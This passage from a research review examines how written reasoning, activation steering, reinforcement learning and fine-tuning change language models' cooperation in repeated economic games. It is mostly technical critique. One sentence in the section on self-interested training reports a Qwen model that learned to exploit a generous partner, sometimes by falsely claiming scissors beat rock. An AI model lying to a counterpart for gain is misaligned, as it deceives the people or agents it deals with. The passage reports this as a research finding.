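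Reasoning still caused the fall in cooperation, since GPT-4o produced the goal without being told to. But the reasoning may have added a self-interested goal rather than a better understanding of the game. One printed plan is not enough to show how often this happened. Sorting the trials by whether the plan mentions self-interest would show whether cooperation fell only in the trials where it does, and stating a goal in the prompt would remove the ambiguity.

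### Switching a model's thinking on and off

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer directly or after "extended thinking", using the same weights in both modes. Li and Shirado capped the extended thinking at 6,144 tokens.

| Game | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperated (of 100) | 100 | 96 |
| Public goods, contributed (of 100) | 99 | 93 |
| Dictator game, average gift (of 100 points) | 41.0 | 32.1 |

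Claude becomes somewhat less generous in the dictator game, but the changes in the two social dilemmas are close to what chance could produce. The same switch took Qwen3-30B from 100 cooperative choices in the prisoner's dilemma to none. The effect of written reasoning on cooperation therefore depends on what the model learned during training to conclude when it reasons.

Unlike GPT-4o, both models have had reasoning training, so even their direct answers may reflect habits that they picked up while learning to reason.

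In the repeated games described earlier, the same switch made little difference to Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Gemini Flash models.

### Fifty rounds with three kinds of prompt

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports a much larger effect in a repeated game. Four instruction-tuned models played copies of themselves in 50-round prisoner's dilemmas with the usual payoffs, and only the last line of the prompt varied. In the direct condition, the model had to answer with one word. In the chain-of-thought condition, it had to think step by step first. In the scratchpad condition, it could reason privately before answering, and the prompt stated that the opponent would not see the reasoning.

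They measure how far play is from a Nash equilibrium, the kind of equilibrium defined earlier. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only one is mutual defection. If the two players cooperate in shares *a* and *b* of the rounds, the distance from it is

*d* = √(2*a*² + 2*b*²).

The distance *d* is 0 if both players always defect and 2 if both always cooperate. It is twice their cooperation rate if they cooperate equally often and more than twice their average rate otherwise, so half of *d* is an upper limit on average cooperation. The table shows average distances, with that limit in brackets.

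| Model | Direct | Chain of thought | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.04 (2%) | 0.04 (2%) | 0.43 (22%) |
| Llama-3 70B | 2.00 (100%) | 0.00 (0%) | 0.93 (47%) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.00 (100%) | 0.44 (22%) | 0.84 (42%) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.00 (100%) | 0.29 (15%) | 1.34 (67%) |

The three larger models always cooperate when they answer directly and mostly defect when they reason step by step. None of them has had reasoning training of the kind used for o1 or R1, so a prompt is enough to turn steady cooperation into defection. (One passage in the paper treats Llama-3 70B's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, but by the paper's own definition it means that the model defected almost throughout.)

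The averages hide large differences between runs. Qwen2.5 32B's chain-of-thought distance has a standard deviation of 0.75 across ten runs, which would fit two runs of steady cooperation and eight of almost constant defection. The scratchpad results also vary widely. The scratchpad prompt permits reasoning but doesn't require it, so the models may have reasoned less, which could explain why they cooperated more.

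A small distance also does not mean that a model played well. The prompt told the models to maximise their own cumulative payoff over many rounds and did not announce a last round, so the backward-induction argument for defecting does not apply. Over 50 rounds, two players who always cooperate earn 150 points each, and two who always defect earn 50 each. Reasoning reduced Llama-3 70B's score by about two thirds.

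#### The equilibrium in the prompt

According to the description of the game, both players defect in the Nash equilibrium, although mutual cooperation would be better for both. A model that reasons step by step may act on this statement, especially as the prompt also calls the model a "rational agent". To check for such influences, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the prompt in several steps. The table gives the first player's cooperation rate (%).

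| Prompt, direct answers only | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Equilibrium statement removed | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Neutral description, game not named | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Payoffs rescaled | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Actions renamed Circle and Square | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

Removing the statement changes little, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that it does not drive their results. But they ran this check only with direct answers. Three of the models were already cooperating every time despite the statement, so they were evidently not following it, and removing it could hardly have raised their cooperation. The concern is about the chain-of-thought condition, where a model rereads and discusses the description before choosing, and the statement's effect there is still unknown.

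In the last row, without the word "Cooperate", the larger models choose the cooperative action only about half the time or less, although the incentives are the same. The perfect cooperation in their direct answers was therefore largely a response to that word. Step-by-step reasoning may have weakened this response by drawing attention to the payoffs, rather than made cooperative models selfish. Running the chain-of-thought prompt with Circle and Square would help to separate these two explanations.

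Reasoning did not always bring the models closer to equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, a game like Assurance in which joint effort has the highest payoff but making the effort alone is risky, all four models coordinated almost perfectly when answering directly. With chain of thought, each model's average distance from equilibrium rose slightly, to between 0.05 and 0.29.

### Reasoning and the length of the record

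The memory-curse experiments provide the widest comparison. Liu and colleagues reran all seven models in all four games with a prompt that asked only for the action and forbade any explanation. The stated 99% chance of another round and the goal of maximising long-run payoff stayed the same.

They emphasise the largest falls, taking for each model the game where reasoning lowers its cooperation most. With eighty past rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperates in the trust game when it answers directly, but cooperates only 6.9% of the time when it reasons. Across all 28 combinations of model and game at that history limit, reasoning lowers cooperation in 17, makes no difference in 7 and raises it in 4. The effect can differ between games even for the same model. Reasoning lowers Gemma-3-12B's rate of choosing the highest claim in the Traveler's dilemma from 100% to 35.3%, but raises its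 contributions to the public good from 0% to 53.0%.

Averaging the published rates over all 28 combinations gives a fuller picture:

| Past rounds visible | Cooperation with reasoning (%) | Without reasoning (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 52 | −29 |
| 1 | 72 | 75 | −3 |
| 2 | 77 | 75 | +2 |
| 10 | 62 | 66 | −4 |
| 80 | 50 | 60 | −10 |

Reasoning has its largest effect when the models have no history of past rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, all seven then cooperate less when they reason, and their average cooperation rate falls from 97% to 43%. Once the history includes one past round, reasoning doesn't lower any model's cooperation rate.

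A calculating reciprocator would behave this way. If neither player can see earlier rounds, neither can reward or punish, and defecting earns more. In this condition, the prompt falsely said that the partner would see the model's action, so a model that believed it had less reason to defect. When players can see the last round, tit-for-tat becomes possible and cooperating can earn more. The single-decision games in which GPT-4o became less cooperative resemble the condition where players can't see earlier rounds.

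When it reasons, Gemma-3-12B cooperates in 2.7% of prisoner's dilemma rounds with no visible history and in 100.0% with one visible round. The second figure would have been 99.8% if both copies had defected in the first round of every game, so Gemma seems to have cooperated even in the first round, when there was no history to see. This may be because the prompt said it would be able to see one round.

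Models cooperate less when they see more past rounds, a pattern called the memory curse, and reasoning makes the drop larger. When the visible history grows from two to eighty rounds, average cooperation falls by 27 points with reasoning and 15 without. Liu and colleagues suggest that models use the extra text to list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

Some of the direct answers are also poor measures of cooperativeness. With two rounds visible, Llama-4-Scout makes the highest claim in the Traveler's dilemma 0.7% of the time without reasoning and 99.2% with it. Its average payoff of 4.00 without reasoning shows that it nearly always made the second-highest claim, which counts as uncooperative under the researchers' strict definition. Reasoning raised its score by shifting it from the second-highest claim to the highest. Chance also affects the results, since each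 setting was run only three times. For example, Mistral-7B's cooperation rate without reasoning in the trust game with forty rounds visible is 72.8%, with a standard deviation of 38.5 points.

### A reminder about the total score

The content of the reasoning can matter more than its amount. In SODE, Jung and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often compared the payoffs of a single round, and they added one sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the best choice for the current round may not give the highest total over the whole game. The goal in the prompt was already the highest total score, so the added sentence was only a hint about how to reach it.

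They tested it on one reasoning-trained and one instruction-tuned model. Their summary table is easy to misread, because it places these single-model results beside averages for whole groups. The reasoning group appears to jump from +0.29 to +0.80 in its gap between generous and extortionate opponents, and the instruction-tuned group appears to slip from −0.03 to −0.10. Comparing each model with itself gives smaller changes:

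| Model | Gap between opponents | Drop after betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.53 → +0.80 | +0.93 → +0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.12 → −0.10 | −0.28 → −0.18 |

Qwen's gap widens by 0.27, about half the increase the summary table suggests, and comes close to the 0.89 expected of tit-for-tat. Llama shifts very slightly toward reciprocity, although the group figures imply a shift away from it.

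Qwen already retaliated sharply, and the reminder did not change this. The gap widened mainly because Qwen cooperated more steadily with generous opponents, while its cooperation with extortioners collapsed quickly with or without the reminder. A model that maximised its total would have cooperated with the extortioners too, since that pays better than constant defection, and would have shown almost no gap. The wider gap therefore shows that the reminder made Qwen better at reciprocating, but not that it made Qwen better at maximising its total.

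A one-sentence reminder largely corrected Qwen's failure to sustain cooperation with generous partners, so the failure was not a fixed result of its training. It is unclear whether the same holds for other reasoning-trained models, because Olmo 3 Think and the distilled DeepSeek model did not receive the reminder in this test.

### Varying the effort setting

Many recent models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) varied this setting over four levels for Gemini 3 Flash in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. They also gave the model a score showing how similar its decisions were to its partner's.

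Similarity can make cooperation attractive even without a second round. Suppose a model expects to end in mutual defection, but believes that if it switches to cooperation, its partner will switch too with probability *s*. Under the payoffs used earlier, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 3*s* on average, so cooperation looks better when *s* is above 1/3. (Many game theorists reject this argument because one player's choice does not cause the other's.)

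Gemini behaved in largely the same way at different levels of reasoning effort. It defected when the stated similarity was low and cooperated when it was high, and more effort made this switch sharper. The written reasoning of the models in the study usually cited their own payoff as a reason, even when they cooperated.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found something similar with a different design. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 gave more weight to the partner's strategy than a set of non-reasoning models did. Because this compares different models, training varies as well as reasoning at the moment of choice. The three reasoning models cooperated every time in a harmony game, where cooperating is also the selfish choice, which shows that they have no general aversion to cooperating.

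Reasoning effort also has mixed effects on teamwork when the teammates' interests don't conflict. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), high effort raised the scores of five of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score by 3.7. On tasks that required initiative, Kimi wrote 26% more at high effort but made fewer tool calls per run (54 instead of 89). It concentrated on its assigned task and more often missed a problem that nobody had been assigned.

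### What is left for training

In single decisions, reasoning at the moment of choice may account for most of the difference between chat and reasoning models. The prompt moved GPT-4o about four fifths of the way to o1's contribution rate. This does not establish that reasoning causes four fifths of the difference, because the two models may differ in other ways, and the effect of a prompt on GPT-4o need not equal the effect of removing reasoning from o1. In repeated games with a short visible record, reasoning usually changes cooperation by only a few points. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's results are the main exception, and their prompt may have encouraged defection.

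Differences in training must still explain why models reach such different conclusions when they reason. With thinking turned on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cooperating, while Qwen3-30B stopped. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, four advanced Anthropic models each cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models rarely cooperated.

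The best evidence for a separate effect of training comes from CoopShift, which compared checkpoints with different weights under the same instruction to write a rationale before each move. DeepSeekMath nearly stopped contributing to the public good after its mathematics training. The later checkpoint may have reasoned differently, but the instruction cannot explain the fall because it did not change. Nemotron-Cascade showed no such fall, so this effect of training is not general.

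The models in CoopEval that defect in single rounds without writing any reasoning are weaker evidence. Reasoning training may have changed their direct answers, but Llama-3 8B, which had no such training, also defected in nearly every round when it answered with one word.

A full test would have the checkpoints immediately before and after reasoning training play the same repeated game, with and without written reasoning. Olmo 3's published checkpoints make this possible. If the two checkpoints play alike in both conditions, the training affects play only by making the model reason by default. If the later checkpoint cooperates less even without written reasoning, the training has changed the model's immediate response to the game. If they differ only with written reasoning, the training has changed how the model reasons about its partner.

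## Interventions on the model: internal activations and further training

Comparing finished models shows how they play, but not what inside them produces a move. Some researchers look for the cause in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Others train a model further on a game, with a reward or demonstrations they choose, and see what it learns.

### A late surge towards cooperation

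Llama-3-8B processes a prompt through 32 layers. Each layer adds to the numbers in a list called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts that list into a probability for every possible next word. The logit lens applies this conversion after an earlier layer to show which next word would be most probable if the model skipped the remaining layers.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the lens on their prisoner's dilemma prompt. They kept only the probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect" and rescaled them to sum to 1. The main readings are averages over 50 invented histories, each 5 to 24 rounds long, in which both players had always defected. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, "Defect" has the higher probability for roughly the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of "Cooperate" then rises to 95.2% just before the end and falls to 39.3% at the final layer.

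The base model has the same surge without the correction. Its reading passes 60% before the halfway point, rises to near 99% and stays there. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the tendency to cooperate comes from pretraining and that later training restrains it. This would fit the near-total cooperation of some base models in CoopShift.

This conclusion rests on one small model. The base readings come from an earlier version of the experiment with different prompts. For the instruction-tuned model, that version gave a peak of about 80% instead of 95.2%, so the choice of prompts can change a reading by about 15 points. The final gap between the two models is about 60 points, too large to dismiss on those grounds, but Lekeas and Stamatopoulos have not remeasured the base model with the new prompts. Meta's instruction-tuned version has also had preference training, so the comparison cannot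 show which stage added the correction.

The lens is a poor guide to what a model does after reasoning. Llama-3 70B has the highest final reading (82.1%, compared with 58.9% for Qwen2.5 72B), but it defected in nearly every round with chain-of-thought prompting. This conflicts with Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's argument that the readings rank the models by how much they cooperate under that prompting. The lens reads the position immediately after the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. In the examples printed in their paper, the 8B model continues from there with "Please respond with your answer", so the lens is comparing two words that the model was not about to write.

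### Changing one direction

A direction in the residual stream is a fixed pattern of weights across its numbers. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos extracted one by averaging the 8B model's activations over two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. If *h* is the residual stream and *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, then *h*·*v* measures how much of the direction is present. They replaced that amount with a chosen value *c*:

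*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* + *cv*.

They made only this change, in a single layer at the last position of the prompt. The probability of "Cooperate" is 0 when *c* is −30 and rises at every step as *c* increases, reaching 92.5% when *c* is +30. The direction therefore affects the balance between the two words. They did not have the altered model play a game, so the effect on actual play is untested.

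Two results make it doubtful that the direction represents cooperativeness in general. First, when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts, the resulting directions closely matched one another but were almost perpendicular to the original. Fixing the amount of the new direction in the model's activations never raised cooperation above 51%. Second, when they added the original direction to the activations in the Stag Hunt, the same change that favours "Cooperate" in the prisoner's dilemma made the model favour hunting hare, the safe option, over the joint hunt. A general disposition to cooperate should have made it favour the joint hunt.

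### A disposition or a response to a word

When the actions are called Circle and Square, the surge disappears, and the reading for the cooperative action peaks early and then declines to 15%. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found similar results in six other games with these labels, where the final reading was always 85% to 93% for whichever action both players had been repeating. Either copying or tit-for-tat would produce this pattern.

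With the original words, the model gives "Cooperate" a probability of 39.3% after an unbroken record of mutual defection, whereas a strict reciprocator would give it 0%. The word itself evidently makes the model more likely to cooperate than the record suggests. This looks more like an association learned from text, where "cooperate" is usually the approved thing to do, than a disposition to treat partners as they have treated the model.

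Other measurements also show little sign of reciprocity in the 8B model. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos wrote 50 further histories in which the opponent had always cooperated. A simple classifier could identify from the activations of any layer which kind of history the model had been given, yet the model favoured "Defect" after all 100 histories. The difference between the two kinds is crude, so the classifier's success shows only that the information was available. The researchers also disabled the five attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) that attend most to the opponent's past moves, which changed the reading by only about 4 points.

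The larger models respond to their partners. The three that always cooperate with one another when they answer directly almost stop cooperating against the 8B model, which defects. The distances from mutual defection in those matches were 0.07 to 0.09, which means the larger model cooperated in at most about three of the 50 rounds. The word "Cooperate" was in the prompt throughout, so it does not prevent retaliation. It may determine how these models treat a partner that has not defected, while their reaction to defection depends on something the activation analysis did not examine.

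### Rewards for points and for moral rules

Training a model on the game itself gives the experimenter control over what the model learns to pursue. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They compared four rewards:

- Game: the model's own points.
- Deontological: a penalty for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round.
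- Utilitarian: the two players' combined points.
- Mixed: the model's own points together with the deontological penalty.

The opponent was either a fixed tit-for-tat player or another language model that was also learning. With the game reward, the model learned to defect, even against tit-for-tat. The moral rewards made it more cooperative and could also make a model abandon a selfish strategy learned from the game reward.

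However, the deontological reward does not require reciprocity. It penalises defection only after the opponent has cooperated, so unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat both avoid every penalty. Adding the model's own points to the reward favours tit-for-tat, because defecting against an opponent who has just defected incurs no penalty and earns more in the current round.

A model card on the website of FriendliAI, a company that hosts AI models, describes a mixed reward of this type. The training used single decisions with invented histories, points on a normalised scale, and a penalty of 0.75 for defecting after the opponent had cooperated. The payoffs varied but always satisfied 2R > T + S. It follows that T − R is less than half of T − S, so if the scale runs from 0 to 1, defecting on a cooperator gains less than 0.5 and loses 0.75. The best policy is then exactly tit-for-tat. The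 card gives these chances of cooperating after each outcome, with the model's own move first:

| Starting model | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training with the same reward made one model a strict reciprocator and the other an almost unconditional cooperator. This evidence is weak because it comes from a model card, but the training method suggests a reason for the difference. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), described earlier, scores each attempt against the average of its group. If every attempt in a group makes the same move and earns the same reward, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. A model that defects after a betrayal only 1% of the time would produce no defection in 85% of groups of 16 (0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85). Mistral may have retaliated too rarely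 for the training to reinforce retaliation.

#### Transfer to other games

Tennant and colleagues also tested their models on four other repeated two-player games, including the Stag Hunt and Chicken, and found that some of the moral strategies carried over. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that these games resemble the training game too closely to prove that the model learned a general principle.

*Pedagogical Games* reports that training with moral rewards on purely numerical games reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive settings. This happened only when the training games were repeated public goods games, not two-player reciprocity games. A model can therefore learn to reciprocate in a game like the prisoner's dilemma without becoming less harmful in other settings.

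### Self-interested training with different partners

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to maximise their own total reward while playing copies of themselves. They did not name the prisoner's dilemma and called its actions A and B, which removed the words that had strongly affected Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's models. Every model at first earned more on average than mutual defection would give, then drifted to mutual defection.

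Each player in this training treats the other as a fixed part of the environment. As long as the partner often cooperates regardless of what the player does, defecting earns more, so the update makes defection more likely. The partner learns the same thing, and soon neither cooperates often enough to reward the other for cooperating.

The outcome changes with a different partner. Piche and colleagues also used a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins every round. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other, depending on private rock, paper or scissors hands that the game reveals afterwards. The players exchange messages, then state how many coins they want. If the coins always go to the player who values them more, and each player is in that position half the time, each averages 50 points per round. If both always demand all ten coins, they split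 them equally and each averages 27.5.

What models learned from a self-interested reward depended on their partner. Copies that learned together ended up defecting against each other. A Qwen model trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, which was overly generous, learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. A model trained with the same reward against a fixed reciprocator, which retaliated, learned to cooperate.

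This last result seems to conflict with Tennant and colleagues' finding that their model learned to defect against tit-for-tat. The games and models differ, and the training methods may also credit moves differently. Piche and colleagues credit a move with the discounted payoffs of all later rounds, so the discount factor acts like the continuation probability in the earlier calculations. If a training method credits each move only with the payoff of its own round, the effective continuation probability is zero, far below the 2/3 needed for tit-for-tat to deter defection with the usual payoffs, and defecting is optimal under the training objective.

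#### Building reciprocity into the update

To train a reciprocator, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a method designed for small networks. An advantage measures how much better a move turned out for a player than the average in comparable games. Let *A* be the learner's advantage in a round, *B* the opponent's advantage and γ the discount factor. Ordinary training adjusts the learner's move in round *t* in proportion to *A*ₜ. Advantage Alignment uses

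*A*ₜ + βγ*B*ₜ(γ*A*ₜ₋₁ + γ²*A*ₜ₋₂ + …),

where β sets the strength of the extra term. The sum in brackets describes how well the learner has been doing recently.

Suppose β and γ are both 1. If the opponent has been exploiting the learner and the sum is −2, a move that gives the opponent an advantage of +1 gets an extra weight of −2, and one that gives it −1 gets +2, so training encourages retaliation. If the recent rounds have gone well and the sum is +2, the signs reverse and training encourages moves that benefit the opponent.

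In the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen2.5-7B models trained this way averaged 2.96 points a round against copies of themselves, close to the 3 they would get by always cooperating. They also defected against constant defectors after losing the first round. Without the extra term, every run ended at 1.0 points a round. The table gives average points in Trust-and-Split for three training methods.

| Trained to increase | With a copy | Against a self-interested learner | That opponent's points |
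|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' combined reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Own reward, with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Rewarding models for the combined total, as Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian reward does, makes them the best partners for one another but leaves them open to exploitation. The reciprocators gain somewhat less from cooperation but lose little to a greedy opponent. They also take some advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 points to their partners' 37.1.

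The method failed in two of eight Qwen runs, which ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues tried it on Olmo 3 7B Instruct with the same settings, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed answers. All these models had already been through post-training, so the results show what reinforcement learning can do to a chat model, not a base model.

### Training on written demonstrations

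Supervised fine-tuning can also change how a model plays. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on written reasoning from the public goods game. They selected passages that considered long-term consequences, whatever move followed. When the model could see eighty past rounds, fine-tuning raised cooperation in all four of their games, by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points, and brought it close to 100% in three of them.

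Cooperation also rose in the Traveler's dilemma, where the cooperative action has a different label, so the model had not just learned to prefer the label in the training examples. However, 98% of the selected passages ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead. The researchers tested it only in self-play, which cannot distinguish the two.

Demonstrations can also come from a formula. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes two sets of training examples for GPT-4o, one containing the best choices for a purely self-interested player and the other the best choices for a morally motivated one. Both sets come from a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. The second player sees that move, so the examples can teach conditional choices directly. The effect of SFT on reciprocity therefore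 depends on which responses the demonstrations contain, and ordinary assistant data may contain few responses to a partner who cheats.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

Reinforcement learning might only strengthen a tendency that the model already had, much as in the reweighting formula discussed earlier.

To test this, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (*Echo Chamber*, 2025) pretrained small models from scratch on mixtures of mathematical text. The mixtures included sets of worked solutions in recognisable formats, so the researchers could trace each answer to the data it resembled. They then rewarded the models for correct answers to school mathematics problems. One 150-million-parameter model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in another. Within one pass through the problems, it was using the second format almost exclusively.

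When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of pretraining text in the first format, the model started with similar proportions but converged on that format during training, even though its answers in the other were more accurate. Models with 1 billion parameters tended to settle on ordinary language instead of code. The pretraining mixture and the model's size both influenced which format the same reward strengthened.

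In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found that reinforcement learning can also teach a model when to use each method it knows. They used SFT to teach versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or either way at random. After reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, models that knew only one method reached about 50% or 60% accuracy. Models that knew both reached at least 95%, because they learned to match the method to the type of puzzle. The researchers saw no new methods emerge.

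Reciprocity has a similar structure, since a reciprocator matches its action to the partner's behaviour. Piche and colleagues' results are compatible with this account. A prompt alone could make their untrained Qwen model play something like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, so training did not have to create the strategy. If so, ordinary self-interested training would have strengthened defection, and Advantage Alignment would have strengthened the conditional pattern.

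Zhao et al. and Krishnamurthy et al. studied small models on mathematics problems. In a repeated game, unlike in mathematics, the best move can change because another player is learning. Krishnamurthy et al. also used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach the model the two methods. A behaviour that exists before reinforcement learning may therefore come from demonstrations rather than pretraining.

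### Changing the order of the stages

In CoopShift, Liu and colleagues had to take each developer's sequence of stages as they found it, and the training data changed along with the method. An experiment from October 2026 avoids both problems, although it concerns survey opinions instead of games. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) along five paths:

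- SFT alone
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then GRPO
- SFT, then DPO, then GRPO
- SFT, then GRPO, then DPO

The training data consisted of survey questions on which two groups of people, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. The researchers varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They could then compare the mix of answers in the training data with the mix of opinions in the model's responses.

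Models from all five training paths exaggerated the majority in the data when they answered directly. The exaggeration was weakest on the two paths that ended with GRPO and stronger after SFT alone or when DPO came last, so the order of training mattered for models that went through both DPO and GRPO. Written reasoning brought the models' answers closer to the proportions in the data.

The stages also differed in how well they could undo an existing leaning. Liu, Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 leanings of different strengths and then trained it further. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture removed any leaning. DPO on a balanced mixture left the leaning almost unchanged, and cancelling a strong one took a clear majority of opposing answers. On some training paths with GRPO, no mixture restored balance. If retaliation responds to training as opinions do, a habit of retaliating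 acquired during SFT could persist through preference training into the finished model.

The same design could test that. Records of past rounds that end in a betrayal would replace the survey questions, and the two sets of answers would be retaliation and forgiveness. An experimenter would vary the proportion of retaliating and forgiving answers, train the base models along the five paths, and measure how often they cooperate after CD and DC against scripted opponents, with randomised action labels. Starting from the same base model each time would separate the effects of the method, the data and the order, which are mixed together in released checkpoints.

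The experiment would need two changes to cover the questions about reciprocity. First, some runs would have to replace the opening SFT stage with demonstrations that teach only the answer format and contain no games. Every path currently begins with SFT because the models need it to answer in the required format, so the design cannot test the effect of applying DPO or GRPO directly to a base model. Second, because GRPO in this experiment rewards the opinions themselves, an additional path would have to reward only correct answers to checkable problems. This would test whether unrelated training changes how a model responds to betrayal.
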